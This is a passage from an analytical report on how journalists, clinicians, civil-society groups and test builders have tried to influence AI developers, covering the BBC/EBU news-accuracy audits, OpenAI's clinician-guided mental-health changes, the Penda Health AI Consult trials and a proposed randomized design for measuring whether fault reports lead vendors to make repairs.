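The BBC graded 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. If the answers were independent, the overall fall was probably between 6 and 22 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The fall in accuracy problems is small enough that it could be due to chance.

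It is much less clear that the BBC's findings caused the improvement. The developers had less than four months to respond to the first report before the second test. The BBC had also switched from paid or business versions of three assistants to free ones, and the method differed slightly, according to the report. New models may explain some of the change. Gemini's accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, and it was running on a model released in 2025 by the second round. ChatGPT used GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy did not improve.

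Gemini's results also show that publishing a finding may not be enough to get the problem fixed. Significant sourcing problems affected about 47% of its answers to the BBC in both rounds, while the other three assistants improved to between 10% and 15%. All four developers could read the same report, so something else, such as each company's priorities or the design of its search system, must have influenced what they fixed.

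The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism and worry about losing visitors to AI assistants. Anyone can still check their factual examples, such as who was pope, but their judgements about context or tone are easier to dispute. The results would be more convincing if outsiders had graded some of the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them.

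Alongside the second report, the broadcasters released a toolkit that classifies the errors. The BBC/EBU categories include invented links, misleading claims about sources and an over-confident tone. A developer could test for these before each release. The broadcasters also asked developers to publish their results regularly by language and market, which would help outsiders find out whether any developer runs such tests.

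In October 2025, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures at an event in Geneva in July 2026, which suggests that it had no newer round. Those figures describe free products from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence of how well current assistants handle news.

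A test from August 2026 produced more favourable results on a different task. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, built questions from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. This test cannot replace a third round, because an assistant can reject well-known propaganda and still misquote a politician.

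### Clinicians and ChatGPT's responses to people in distress

Practitioners influenced a model more directly in OpenAI's work on mental health. In October 2025, the company announced that it had changed how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, and unhealthy emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 clinicians with mental health experience helped by writing ideal responses, commenting on the model's answers and rating how safe different answers were.

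OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common in actual use, depending on the subject. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

The clinicians' work almost certainly reached the model, because OpenAI used it to define the behaviour it was training for. It is less certain how much of the improvement came from their work. GPT-4o belonged to an older generation, so part of the difference in the clinicians' comparison may come from general progress. OpenAI also had other reasons to act, including a widely publicised lawsuit filed in August 2025 by the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide, which may have made the problem urgent.

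OpenAI chose the clinicians, set the standards and measured the results. An outside body could have applied the clinicians' criteria to conversations OpenAI had not seen. Even then, better answers would not show that fewer people came to harm. Showing that would require following people after the conversation, which raises serious problems of privacy and consent. Because suicide is rare, a study would also need a very large number of participants.

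### An AI tool in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI tool in real patient care. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, runs while the officer types notes into the electronic record. It sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern or a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer makes the final decision.

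*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians' experience changed the tool. An early version would have checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about reversing it, so Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician finished each section. Clinicians also received too many alerts about missing details in patient histories, and some alerts were for tests that the clinics did not offer, so Penda rewrote the model's instructions. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool had become slow when many people used it at once, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

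None of these repairs required OpenAI to retrain GPT-4o. Penda controlled the instructions and worked with the vendor of its record system, so it could act on complaints itself. A hospital that buys a finished scribe usually has much less control.

In the first study, about half of Penda's clinicians received AI Consult, through a process that Korom and colleagues describe as equivalent to random allocation. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample of 5,666. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Concealing the groups made favouritism in the ratings less likely, but the company still had a large role in evaluating its own model.

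A second study was more independent. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 103 clinical officers. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. However, three of the article's authors worked for Penda.

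Expert reviewers again judged notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with AI Consult. But the rate of treatment failure within 14 days, the trial's main measure, did not differ significantly. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients seen with the tool and 401 seen without it. The adjusted estimate is the better one, but it is compatible with a useful benefit or none. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors,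 estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Part of the potential benefit was lost because clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Improving the model further might therefore achieve less than finding out why clinicians ignored good advice.

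During the first study, Penda appointed clinicians to coach their colleagues and told each user how often they had left serious alerts unresolved. The tool's effect grew after this began. But Penda had also just improved the tool's speed and alerts, so the study can't fully separate the effect of better software from the effect of coaching and feedback.

Both studies compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. They are good evidence about the tool, but only indirect evidence that clinicians' input improved it, because neither study compared the original version with the one clinicians helped revise.

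### Participants who saw little or no effect

Some who tried to influence developers concluded that they had failed. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and later brought in universities, charities and campaign groups. Access Now, a digital rights organization, resigned in October 2020. It said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also favoured banning some uses of AI, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, which was difficult to pursue in a body that included companies selling the technology.

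The Partnership defends its approach by arguing that companies and their critics need somewhere to develop shared guidance. Its later record gives this argument some support. The Partnership helped launch the AI Incident Database, and in 2023 it published a framework for the responsible use of AI-generated media. Its first supporters included OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS, and several supporters later published accounts of how they applied the framework.

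These accounts show that companies acknowledged the guidance and compared their work with it. They are weaker evidence that it changed products, because companies can choose examples that already fit the guidance. Access Now's resignation reflects only one member's judgement and came before the framework existed. Both sides would have stronger evidence if the Partnership had recorded each request from civil society and what the companies did about it.

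Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had built safety tests for problems such as bias, toxicity and risks to mental health. The interviewees were often unsure whether developers, or anyone else, used their tests. One had put a test online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but still did not know if any developer had adopted it.

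The interviewees who worked in industry relied on internal tests rather than published ones for their own safety evaluations. They updated these tests with information from users and from people who deliberately tried to make the system fail. Only one of the five regularly updated a published test. Another had planned to but lost the incentive, not knowing whether anyone was using the test. A test can become outdated partly because developers never tell its maker whether it is useful.

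A sample of five people, mostly from the researchers' own professional network, cannot show how common this is. A lack of feedback also does not prove that nobody used the tests, because a company might run one privately. Li and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could collect information on which tests developers use. A boundary organization could do this for its own tests by requiring developers to report back in return for access to new cases.

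### A design that would measure influence

A boundary organization could measure its influence by delaying some findings. The vendor could not act on the organization's evidence about those faults during the delay, so any improvement in them would show roughly what happens without a report. The study would work as follows:

1. **Log every finding.** Before contacting the vendor, staff record the fault, its severity, the product version and the date.
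2. **Build a held-out test for each fault.** They also decide in advance what counts as a repair, such as the failure rate falling by at least half.
3. **Choose at random which findings to send.** The organization sends half now and the rest after six months.
4. **Record dated responses.** The log shows when the vendor received each report, replied, added a test and released a change, and what reason it gave.
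5. **Retest everything after six months.** Graders do not know which faults the vendor had heard about.

In a hypothetical example, an organization has found 60 faults and reports 30 of them to the vendor, delaying its reports on the other 30. Six months later, the vendor has repaired 18 of the reported faults and 6 of the others. About six of the 18 repairs would probably have happened anyway, so the reports led to about 12. If the organization claimed credit for all 18, it would overstate its influence by half.

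The vendor repaired 60% of the faults in one group and 20% in the other, a difference of 40 percentage points. With only 60 faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 63 points. The study could therefore establish that the reports had an effect, but not precisely how large it was. Several organizations could combine their results if they used the same definitions.

If a fault could seriously hurt someone, the organization should report it at once and leave it out of the comparison between prompt and delayed reports. Delaying reports of less serious faults may do little harm, because a small vendor can handle only a limited number at a time and some would have to wait anyway. Choosing their order at random would be as fair as most alternatives. The result would apply only to less serious faults, and vendors may respond quite differently to dangerous ones.

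Reporting a fault in one group can also affect faults in the other. A vendor that learns its scribe drops "denies" may change the software in a way that also preserves "no history of", even though staff have not yet reported that fault. The waiting group would then improve because of the report, and the study would underestimate the effect of reporting. Staff can reduce this problem by putting related faults in the same group. The vendor may also hear about a waiting fault from a hospital. Staff should record this but keep the fault in its original group, because moving it would undo the random assignment.

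Testing the waiting faults on the vendor's servers could also reveal them to the vendor. Testers could hide those cases among many more ordinary consultations. If the vendor keeps old versions of its system, testers could wait until the six months are over and test several versions at once, which would expose the cases only at the end.

The log is useful even without a comparison group. For example, Anthropic's totals for Project Glasswing show where reports get stuck, though not how many patches maintainers would have written without Anthropic's help.

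Measuring harm would take a further study in hospitals. If a vendor agreed to introduce a repaired scribe to wards in random order, auditors could compare signed notes with recordings before and after each ward received it. They should count the errors that remain after the clinician's check, because those can reach a patient. They should also record whether clinicians checked less carefully because they trusted the new version, since that could cancel some of the benefit.

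Someone other than the boundary organization should do the final count, because a body whose funding depends on its influence has a conflict of interest in measuring that influence. The plan should be public before the first report goes out, and it should include a commitment to publish the result even if the vendor repaired just as many of the faults that were not reported to it.
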